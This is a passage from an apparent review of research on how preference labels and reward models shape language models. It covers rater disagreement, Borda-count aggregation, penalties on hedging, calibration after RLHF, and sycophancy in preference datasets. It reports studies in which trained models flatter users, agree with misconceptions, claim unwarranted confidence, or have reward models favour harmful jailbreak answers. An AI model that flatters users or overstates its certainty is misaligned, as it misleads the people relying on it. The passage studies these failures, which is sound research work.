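Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish errors from human label variation. They define errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. The remaining disagreement is human label variation, which comes from real ambiguity and from differences in what people value. They believe developers neither can nor should eliminate this variation, and argue for preserving it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German).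 They want developers to recruit raters by quota to reflect the target population, as pollsters do, and to publish every rater's label instead of a consensus. When a system has to make a single decision, they suggest following courts, which issue one ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

Xu and colleagues argue that most disagreement is legitimate, citing Zhang and colleagues' sorting of disagreements as evidence that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of cases. The sorting can't support that number, because it counts mistakes in the answers and can't detect careless raters. But the argument from values doesn't depend on the number. A minority's considered view about physical punishment is worth recording even if most disagreements elsewhere are rater errors.

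Ghafouri and colleagues would keep genuine differences and Xu and colleagues would remove errors, so the two position papers conflict less than they seem to. In practice, they disagree about what to do when nobody knows the cause of a disagreement, which is the usual situation. Keeping every rating means treating a score of 10 for a polite greeting as a point of view, while filtering by consistency may remove people whose views are merely more permissive or more finely graded. Repeating some items would help to distinguish errors from genuine differences, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of them would add about 5% to the cost. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students matched their own verdicts only 60% of the time when the question format changed, which suggests that many disagreements would disappear if raters judged the same items again.

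A consistent rater can still be wrong. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean comforting and another takes it to mean informative, each can still repeat their own verdicts perfectly. A rater who always rewards flattery can be just as consistent. Filtering by consistency on repeated items would therefore remove much of the random error but leave the systematic error.

### How a reward model combines its raters

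Developers who keep every label still have to combine them, because a standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such labels ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the votes against the other options.

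Suppose 100 raters compare a short, a medium and a long answer to one prompt.

| Raters | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Short | Medium | Long |
| 30 | Medium | Long | Short |
| 10 | Long | Medium | Short |

The short answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average share is 60%. The medium answer gets only 40% against the short one but 90% against the long one, an average of 65%. The long answer averages 25%. The medium answer therefore has the highest Borda count and gets the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer the short answer to both alternatives. (The vote shares come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues.)

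The reason lies in how the model fits the votes. No set of three Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three results, because a majority for short over medium requires short to have the higher score, and short would then have to beat long by more than medium does. Training settles for matching each answer's total:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side is the total share of votes that the model predicts for answer $a$ against all the others, and the right side is the total it received. The medium answer received 1.3 and the short one 1.2, and since $\sigma$ rises with the reward, the medium answer must get a higher reward. With the long answer's reward set to zero, the fitted values are about 1.17 for medium and 1.03 for short. The model predicts that 54% of raters prefer medium to short, when only 40% do. Training a policy on these rewards with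 $\beta = 0.1$ would widen the gap. If the base policy gave both answers equally often, the trained policy would give the medium answer about four times as often as the short one.

One could defend the medium answer as a compromise, since no rater puts it last. The long answer's influence is harder to defend. Without it, the short answer beats the medium one by 60 to 40, so adding an option that only 10 people like best reverses the order of the other two. Raters could also manipulate the result. If 11 of the 60 who favour the short answer falsely claimed to prefer long to medium, the medium answer's average would drop to 59.5% and the short answer would win.

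Borda count also doesn't account for how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, but a few need it to afford college. If 80% of raters prefer the answer that omits the grant, that answer's reward is 1.39 higher, however much the omission harms the other 20%. No method can correct this reliably from choices alone, because a slight preference and a strong one produce the same label.

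If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, then under mild conditions the reward model still ranks the answers by their average value to the raters. Momentary lapses may roughly fit that description, but differences in values don't, because they affect some answers much more than others.

These results assume unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models have few labels per prompt and use the same weights for all prompts, so Borda count is only a rough guide to their behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without indicating which standard each label followed. They first had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the pairs by the opposite standard, because otherwise the standard could be predicted from the prompt. This made the conflict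 sharper than it was in the original data. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of pairs, the one trained on helpfulness labels in 52%, and the one trained on both in 25%.

They also tried reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of the range. In the better version, this reduced the preference for harmful answers from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

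Zhang and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary disagreements. A model trained on HelpSteer2's averaged or majority labels should give two answers similar scores when raters are divided. On a five-point scale, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they were divided, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. Standard reward models were no better than guessing at identifying the divided pairs, even after training on every individual label. Models that predicted a range of scores did somewhat better, with results between 0.55 and 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Such a model can flag a pair for review, but careless raters and raters with opposing values can both produce a wide range of scores.

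## Do raters reward confident answers over accurate ones?

Raters can recognise a confident tone at once, but checking an answer's accuracy often takes much longer or requires knowledge they lack. If they treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, their labels will favour confident answers even when those answers are wrong. A model trained on such labels may then express more certainty than its accuracy warrants. Studies of raters, reward models and trained models have all found signs of this. However, the bias is mainly against expressed doubt, and it is much clearer in reward models than in the human labels used to train them.

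### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers experimentally. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a style instruction to some prompts. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Raters saw the answers but not the instructions. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third judged how assertive and how complex each answer was. Each rater could join only one group, so judging an answer's assertiveness could not influence their quality scores.

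The instructions might also have changed the answers' accuracy, so the researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. The table shows how often the raters and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

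Raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the reverse. If every error the raters marked was real, they caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers but fewer than one in ten in assertive answers, even though their instructions asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They also missed more misrepresentations of the prompt in assertive answers, which they could have found by rereading the prompt. Raters marked this error in 2.6% of assertive answers, and the researchers marked it in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%.

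The researchers' percentages represent only 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the assertive answers may not really have been less accurate. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The evidence that raters missed more errors in the assertive answers is stronger, because the gap between the two columns grows from about 5 points to 22. But this comparison depends on the researchers' own judgement, which Hosking and colleagues acknowledge was not strictly unbiased.

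An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 900 answers, compared the quality scores with errors that a separate group had marked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The comparison may understate how much raters care about accuracy, since an error that everyone overlooks cannot affect it. Whether raters miss a factual error or notice it and don't mind, the effect on training is much the same, because the label contains little information about accuracy.

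### Does an assertive tone raise the score?

In the tone experiment, the correlation between rated assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear. Sounding sure may raise an answer's score, but readers may also find an answer more assertive because it is good, for example because it is specific and well organised.

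Other factors could also produce a correlation even if raters don't prefer confidence. A refusal is neither assertive nor useful, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. If the calculation included refusals, they would have created part of the correlation. The wording of the question may have added to it, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was. Persuasiveness is close to quality, so raters were partly scoring quality twice.

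The hidden instructions are better evidence that tone affects scores, because the researchers chose the tone in advance. Answers written under the assertive instruction got slightly higher quality scores than ordinary answers, and those written under the cautious instruction got the lowest. But the cautious instruction changed the answers' length and content as well as their tone. A cleaner test would keep the content the same and only add or remove a phrase such as "I think".

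### A bias against doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant to score short answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements ("It's...") scored 4.03 on average, answers with added certainty ("I'm certain it's...") scored 0.82, and hedged answers ("I think it's...") scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these averages would correspond to raters preferring a plain statement to a hedged one more than 99% of the time, and to one with added certainty about 96% of the time.

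The human labels were much less lopsided. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train the reward model for phrases that express certainty or doubt. Phrases of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so a text with one was preferred about 47% of the time. Phrases of certainty appeared in 2.72% of preferred texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, so a text with one was preferred about 48% of the time. In direct comparisons, annotators favoured text without such phrases over text with either kind by 9%, and text expressing certainty over text expressing doubt by 8%.

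The claim that raters like confidence is therefore too broad. In these labels, raters slightly disfavor expressed doubt but show no preference for emphatic certainty. This is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' results, because an answer can sound assertive just by not qualifying its statements.

Readers take plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capitals, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. A policy that learns to leave out hedges will therefore sound confident even if its answers never express certainty.

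It is less clear that the human labels caused the reward model's bias. A win rate of 47% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12, while the reward model scored plain answers 5.89 above hedged ones. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first describes long texts that contain a hedge somewhere and the second very short answers. Still, the reward model seems to have exaggerated a small bias or learned to penalize hedging from something else that occurs with it. Also, one of the four datasets is synthetic, so not all of the labels reflect human choices.

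Raters may also have good reason to prefer unhedged answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which tested how well language models signal their errors, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. A rater who cared only about accuracy but could not check the facts would do well to pick the unhedged answer. But a policy trained on such choices can earn a higher reward by dropping the hedge without correcting the answer, and if it does, hedging stops being a useful warning of errors.

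People react strongly to hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants decided at each turn whether to accept an AI system's contribution. When the researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns where the system was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system placed its own hedges, 69% of them fell on errors, and acceptance of the correct turns it hedged dropped from 87% to 49%. The overall differences between self-hedging and no hedging were not statistically significant, and accepting an answer is different from rating its quality. Still, the results suggest that a model whose hedges are only roughly accurate would lose credit for many correct answers.

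The labelling task may encourage the bias because raters seldom find out which answers were wrong, so they have little chance to learn that a hedge was useful. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review research on human conversation in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* and report that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility once they turn out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedge lasts longer. In a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants learned after every question whether the system had been right. When the system hedged all of its wrong answers and no others, participants soon relied on almost none of the hedged answers and almost all of the confident ones.

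### Reward models and stated confidence

Some models also state their confidence as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how such numbers affect reward models. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better, and added random confidence scores from 0 to 10. When they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its pair. The models also chose the worse answer much more often when it had a high score and the better answer had a low one.

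The reward models probably did not learn this preference directly from raters. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack prompts that ask for a confidence score, so the models had few examples of how raters judge such scores. The models may have generalised from raters' labels on answers with ordinary hedges, or the preference may come from the underlying language models' pretraining text.

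More recent reward models have the same weakness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led a major benchmark at the time. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct and incorrect answers from four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. A good reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a direct one, since the hedge warns the reader. All five preferred the direct wrong answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also offered each model a choice of low, medium or high stated confidence. The level a model preferred was at best weakly correlated with whether it could identify the correct answer (rank correlations from 0.00 to 0.35).

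Length and formatting are likewise easy to judge at a glance. Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave longer answers higher scores until the text became repetitive, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists both length and the number of paragraphs among the features that can raise a reward regardless of helpfulness. Length bias varies in direction between reward models, unlike the penalty on hedging. On mathematics questions, Fein and colleagues found that the OpenAssistant model favoured wordy correct answers, while several newer models penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The makers of the newer models had selected data to remove the bias towards length and seem to have overcorrected. A preference about length or formatting can also be a matter of taste, as it may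 have been in many of the disputed pairs that Zhang and colleagues sorted, whereas a rater who prefers a wrong answer because it has no hedge has made a mistake.

### Confidence after preference training

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after RLHF to find where overconfidence begins. The earlier versions hedged more often than they added expressions of certainty, and the RLHF versions did the opposite. This seems to conflict with the labels, which did not favour expressions of certainty over plain statements. The prompts may explain the difference, since most of them asked the model to express how certain it was. A plain statement would not have met that request, so the model had to either hedge or express certainty, and the OpenAssistant reward model scored certainty well above hedging.

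Hosking and colleagues found something similar when they compared Llama 2 with Cohere's Command, which had not gone through RLHF. Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command at the same rated quality. The researchers call this preliminary evidence because the two models differed in many other ways.

Stated confidence can be compared with accuracy directly. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers that it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

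$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. A model whose stated confidence is always 100% and whose accuracy is 75% has an ECE of 25 points.

Leng and colleagues measured ECE for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B before and after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. They compared training in which no prompts asked the model to state its confidence with training in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. In the second version, an ordinary reward model scored the answer and the stated confidence together. The table shows Llama3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when it answered without reasoning first. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average stated confidence if it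 was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 93% |
| RLHF without confidence requests | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 94% |
| RLHF with confidence requests | 77.5% | 22.2 points | almost 100% |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. In the setting shown here, RLHF lowered Llama3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on four of six datasets, because accuracy rose more than confidence. It raised Mistral-7B's ECE on five of the six. The effect is much clearer when the reward model scores stated confidence during training. Llama3-8B then learned to claim near-certainty whatever the question, with an implied average confidence of about 99% or more on all six datasets, although its accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%.

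RLHF does not always make a model more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against the reward model that had led the benchmark. The Llama model's stated confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels. This is only a partial exception, because Meta had already tuned the starting model for conversation, and that training may have raised its confidence.

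The same experiment shows that correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty on length, and the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score as a lack of confidence. But accuracy fell by far more than confidence rose, so the model became overconfident mainly because it got more answers wrong.

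Recent models remain poorly calibrated. Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% among five commercial models. Some of these models used hedges and expressions of certainty appropriately, while others tended to sound surer when they were wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so the hedges contained some information. But sorting the answers by how certain they sounded separated right from wrong with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Raters may not be responsible for all of this, since commercial models go through several kinds of training besides preference training.

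### Rewarding accurate confidence

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to stop a reward model from favouring high confidence regardless of quality. In the first, they make copies of both answers in a preference pair, one with a high confidence score and one with a low one. They then fine-tune the reward model to prefer high confidence on the answer that won ($y_w$) and low confidence on the one that lost ($y_l$):

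$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w^{\text{high}}) - r(y_w^{\text{low}})\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_l^{\text{low}}) - r(y_l^{\text{high}})\big)$$

The second method leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

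where $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 3. An answer that scores 4 receives 4.8 if the model claimed 90% confidence and 3.2 if it claimed 10%. For an answer that scores 2, the same claims give 1.2 and 2.8, so the model does better by admitting doubt.

On CommonsenseQA, the first method reduced Llama3-8B's ECE from 17.3 points to 12.1 and the second reduced it to 4.6, both with slightly higher accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, where the model answered without working through the problem and got only about one in ten right, ECE remained above 80 points. Even on CommonsenseQA, most of the improvement came from lower stated confidence overall, and stated confidence did not become better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The probability that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 58% after ordinary RLHF, 56% with the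 first method and 58% with the second.

An adaptation of the first method to DPO lowered Mistral-7B's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 17.7 points to 5.1. Ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs lowered it to 11.6, so part of the improvement came from the added data. The adapted method also separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. But on SciQ, a set of science questions, its ECE was 9.7 points, compared with 1.5 for ordinary DPO on the extra data.

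Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations instead. They average the difference in activations between hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, treat the result as a direction that represents hedging, and remove it. This reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models without significantly lowering their accuracy on a general benchmark. Afterward, the models tended to score a direct answer higher when they had ranked the correct answer first, and a hedged one higher when they had not.

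The methods of Leng and colleagues do not need known correct answers, which makes them inexpensive to use but vulnerable to rater error. The first method treats the answer raters preferred as the one that deserves confidence, and the second relies on a reward model trained on the same kind of comparison. If raters overlook a factual mistake because an answer sounds authoritative, both methods can reward the policy for stating that mistake with high confidence.

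## Do raters reward answers that agree with the user?

Raters can easily see whether an answer agrees with the user. If they favour agreement for its own sake, their labels will teach models sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering users when the answer should correct or qualify what they said. But agreement is often right. If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a rater who prefers an answer that agrees has made no mistake. Human labels show a modest preference for answers that agree with the user, but much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Whether raters also favour agreement when the user is wrong depends on the dataset and the kind of claim.

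### Does matching the user's views help an answer win?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the preference in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset, HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison gave a value $\phi_i$ of +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

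$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward difference split into named features, so $\alpha_i$ is the reward for having more of feature $i$. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs held out from the fitting, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though an authoritative tone predicted more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. With the other features equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A six-point effect means the matching answer wins 56% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. Strong optimization pressure can turn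 even a difference this small into a large change in behaviour.

The regression doesn't show how much of this agreement was a mistake. Its measure of matching the user includes agreeing with true beliefs and respecting tastes, such as leaving mushrooms out of a recipe for a user who dislikes them. Because truthfulness is a separate feature, the regression should attribute less of the raters' preference for correct answers to agreement, but only as far as GPT-4 could tell which answer was true.

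### Persuasive agreement against correction

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases in which the user was wrong, using 266 misconceptions. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty, based on how probable Claude 2, an Anthropic model, rated each one. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest, and the claim that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state was among the hardest. The researchers acknowledge that a few of the statements may be true. In each test, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user without giving details, another corrected the user and explained why, and a third agreed. To make the agreeing answers convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 drafts of each and used a reward model to pick the best.

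The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The 95% is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the agreeing answer gave a polished argument and the bare correction gave none. The 45% is stronger evidence, since both answers gave arguments. But the researchers had made the agreeing answers as persuasive as they could, and ordinary preference pairs may contain few answers like that.

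Five crowdworkers without internet access then compared each explained correction with an answer that agreed with the user. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, so those who chose the false answer probably found it convincing, and can't have chosen it because it agreed with their own views. Sharma and colleagues expected the labels to be more reliable because the raters and users were different people. Raters judging answers to their own mistaken questions might do worse.

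### Selecting and training with the reward model

Sharma and colleagues tracked three kinds of sycophancy to see what happens when developers optimize against such a reward model. Feedback sycophancy is praising an argument more when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy is changing an answer to fit the user's suggestion. Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, here the wrong author for a famous poem, without correcting it.

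Optimizing for a reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the Claude 2 reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. When another Anthropic model was trained with a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose and mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend. Evidently, the effect depends on the method and the starting model as well as on the labels.

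The researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant promised to give it. With this addition, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers.

In a harder test, they instructed a model to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 answers to each misconception. An ideal selector, which would choose a truthful answer whenever there was one, still chose sycophantic answers for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, while the Claude 2 reward model did so for about 75%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model preferred a sycophantic answer even though at least one truthful answer was available.

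Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier training also contributed. They add that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalized it. This supports the claim that the reward model failed to correct sycophancy, which is weaker than the claim that raters cause it.

Chen, Huang and Chen, in *Self-Augmented Preference Alignment for Sycophancy Reduction in LLMs*, object that studies of human feedback and sycophancy have mostly used proprietary models and indirect analysis. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, instead tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. The three benchmarks covered giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and flattery in personal advice. After supervised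 fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points.

Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In two of the three models, fine-tuning data and preference data activated the pattern about equally on average. But there was far more fine-tuning data, and it included the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly in each model. The researchers caution that these measurements don't prove causation.

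These results are strong evidence against the idea that sycophancy begins with preference labels, at least in these three models. They are less informative about human raters. AI feedback is now the default source of preference labels, so a model's preference training may involve few human judgements. The example answers used in fine-tuning may also come from older models that had their own preference training. If so, rater bias could enter before the stage where Yang and colleagues tested for it.

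### Comfort in personal advice

Agreement need not concern a fact. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. They compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, using GPT-4o to check for four behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the answer does | More common in preferred answers? |
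|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | Reassures the user and offers sympathy without criticism | Yes |
| Indirect language | Hedges, or makes suggestions in place of firm recommendations | Yes |
| Indirect action | Recommends coping or reflection, but nothing that would change the situation | No significant difference |
| Accepting the framing | Goes along with the user's assumptions | No significant difference |

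The two behaviours that were more common in preferred answers concern wording, and the other two concern substance. Raters seem to have liked a gentle manner, but they didn't clearly favour answers that left bad assumptions unchallenged. Reassurance can also be what a person needs, and the comparison doesn't separate those cases from flattery. Some of the labels weren't human, since 99 of the queries came from UltraFeedback, a dataset built with AI feedback.

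The evidence that raters slightly disfavour expressed doubt is mostly about general text and factual answers, so it may not conflict with the result for indirect language. "I think it's Canberra" suggests that the speaker may not know, while "you might try talking to her" leaves the decision to the user.

*ELEPHANT*, the 2026 version of the paper, again reports that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) describe the differences *ELEPHANT* found across four datasets as significant but small.

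### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built an AI grader to tell appropriate agreement from sycophancy. It lists the user's claims and labels each one as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It also notes how open the user seems to criticism and how much harm a wrong response could do. Then it scores how the answer treats each claim on an agreeability scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Fixed rules combine these judgements. They flag an answer for inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correction, and for inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid claim.

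In one of the paper's examples, a tenant plans to destroy her landlord's ratings from several fake accounts after he ignored black mould until her daughter became ill. She deserves sympathy, but not support for the fake reviews. An answer can also agree with a user implicitly. If a user asks how vaccines cause autism, an answer that calls the science "complex and still debated" leaves a false belief uncorrected.

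The researchers applied the grader to three human preference datasets, keeping only conversations in which the user made at least one claim. They measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. This margin counts all agreement, whether or not it was warranted.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
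|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters preferred more agreeable answers on average, but ties were the most common result in every dataset. The margins were smaller for inappropriate agreement. Preferred answers were flagged for it more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were flagged for inappropriate pushback less often, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for pushback was about twice the gap for agreement. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may be a reasonable dislike of being corrected when one is right.

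The agreeability margin varies much more when the comparisons are grouped by kind of claim. The table shows the margin for some of these groups, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
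| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's view of themselves | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |

If raters cared only about whether the user was right, the margins would be positive for valid claims and negative for invalid ones. Community Alignment roughly fits that pattern. In HH-RLHF, the margin is much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, but it is still positive. Chatbot Arena's margin is largest where agreement is least appropriate. Its users who wanted to hear that they had behaved well apparently voted for answers that said so.

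The margin also varied with the user's attitude. In Chatbot Arena, it was 21.8 points on valid claims when the user seemed closed to criticism and 13.4 when the user seemed to welcome it. On invalid claims from users who seemed to welcome criticism, the margin was −3.5, so these voters slightly preferred the answer that challenged them more.

The figure of −2.3 is far below +23.4, but it is not clearly different from zero. The groups could contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would make the standard error roughly five to seven points. Community Alignment also looks less resistant to sycophancy in other parts of the data. Among its US annotators, the margin was +10.1 on invalid factual claims and only +3.4 on valid ones.

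### How both studies can be right

Two analyses of HH-RLHF found effects of similar size, and both point to a real but modest preference for answers that agree with the user. In one, when two answers differed in agreeability, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time (35.5 out of 60.4). The other used a regression, which tries to hold other qualities equal, and found a figure of at most about 56% for answers that matched the user's views. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably contribute to sycophancy, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their own results weaken the simple story that preference data teaches models to flatter.

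The two studies' conclusions differ mainly on how much of the raters' preference for agreement was a mistake. Sharma and colleagues' regression could not answer this because it pooled warranted and unwarranted agreement. Their misconception test isolated unwarranted agreement, but it used unusually persuasive false answers. The second study looked at ordinary answers and found that raters usually favoured agreement where it was appropriate. A reward model can therefore learn a sensible preference from most of its data and still fail when a convincing argument supports a falsehood that is hard to spot.

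The raters' role may also matter. Voters in Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF crowdworkers act as the user, and Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a setting like Community Alignment may lead people to judge answers more critically. The datasets also differ in their topics and answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the raters' role contributes. Community Alignment's many ties don't fully explain its lower margin, because raters chose the more agreeable answer only 52% of the time even when the answers differed in agreeability.

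### Where an AI grader can go wrong

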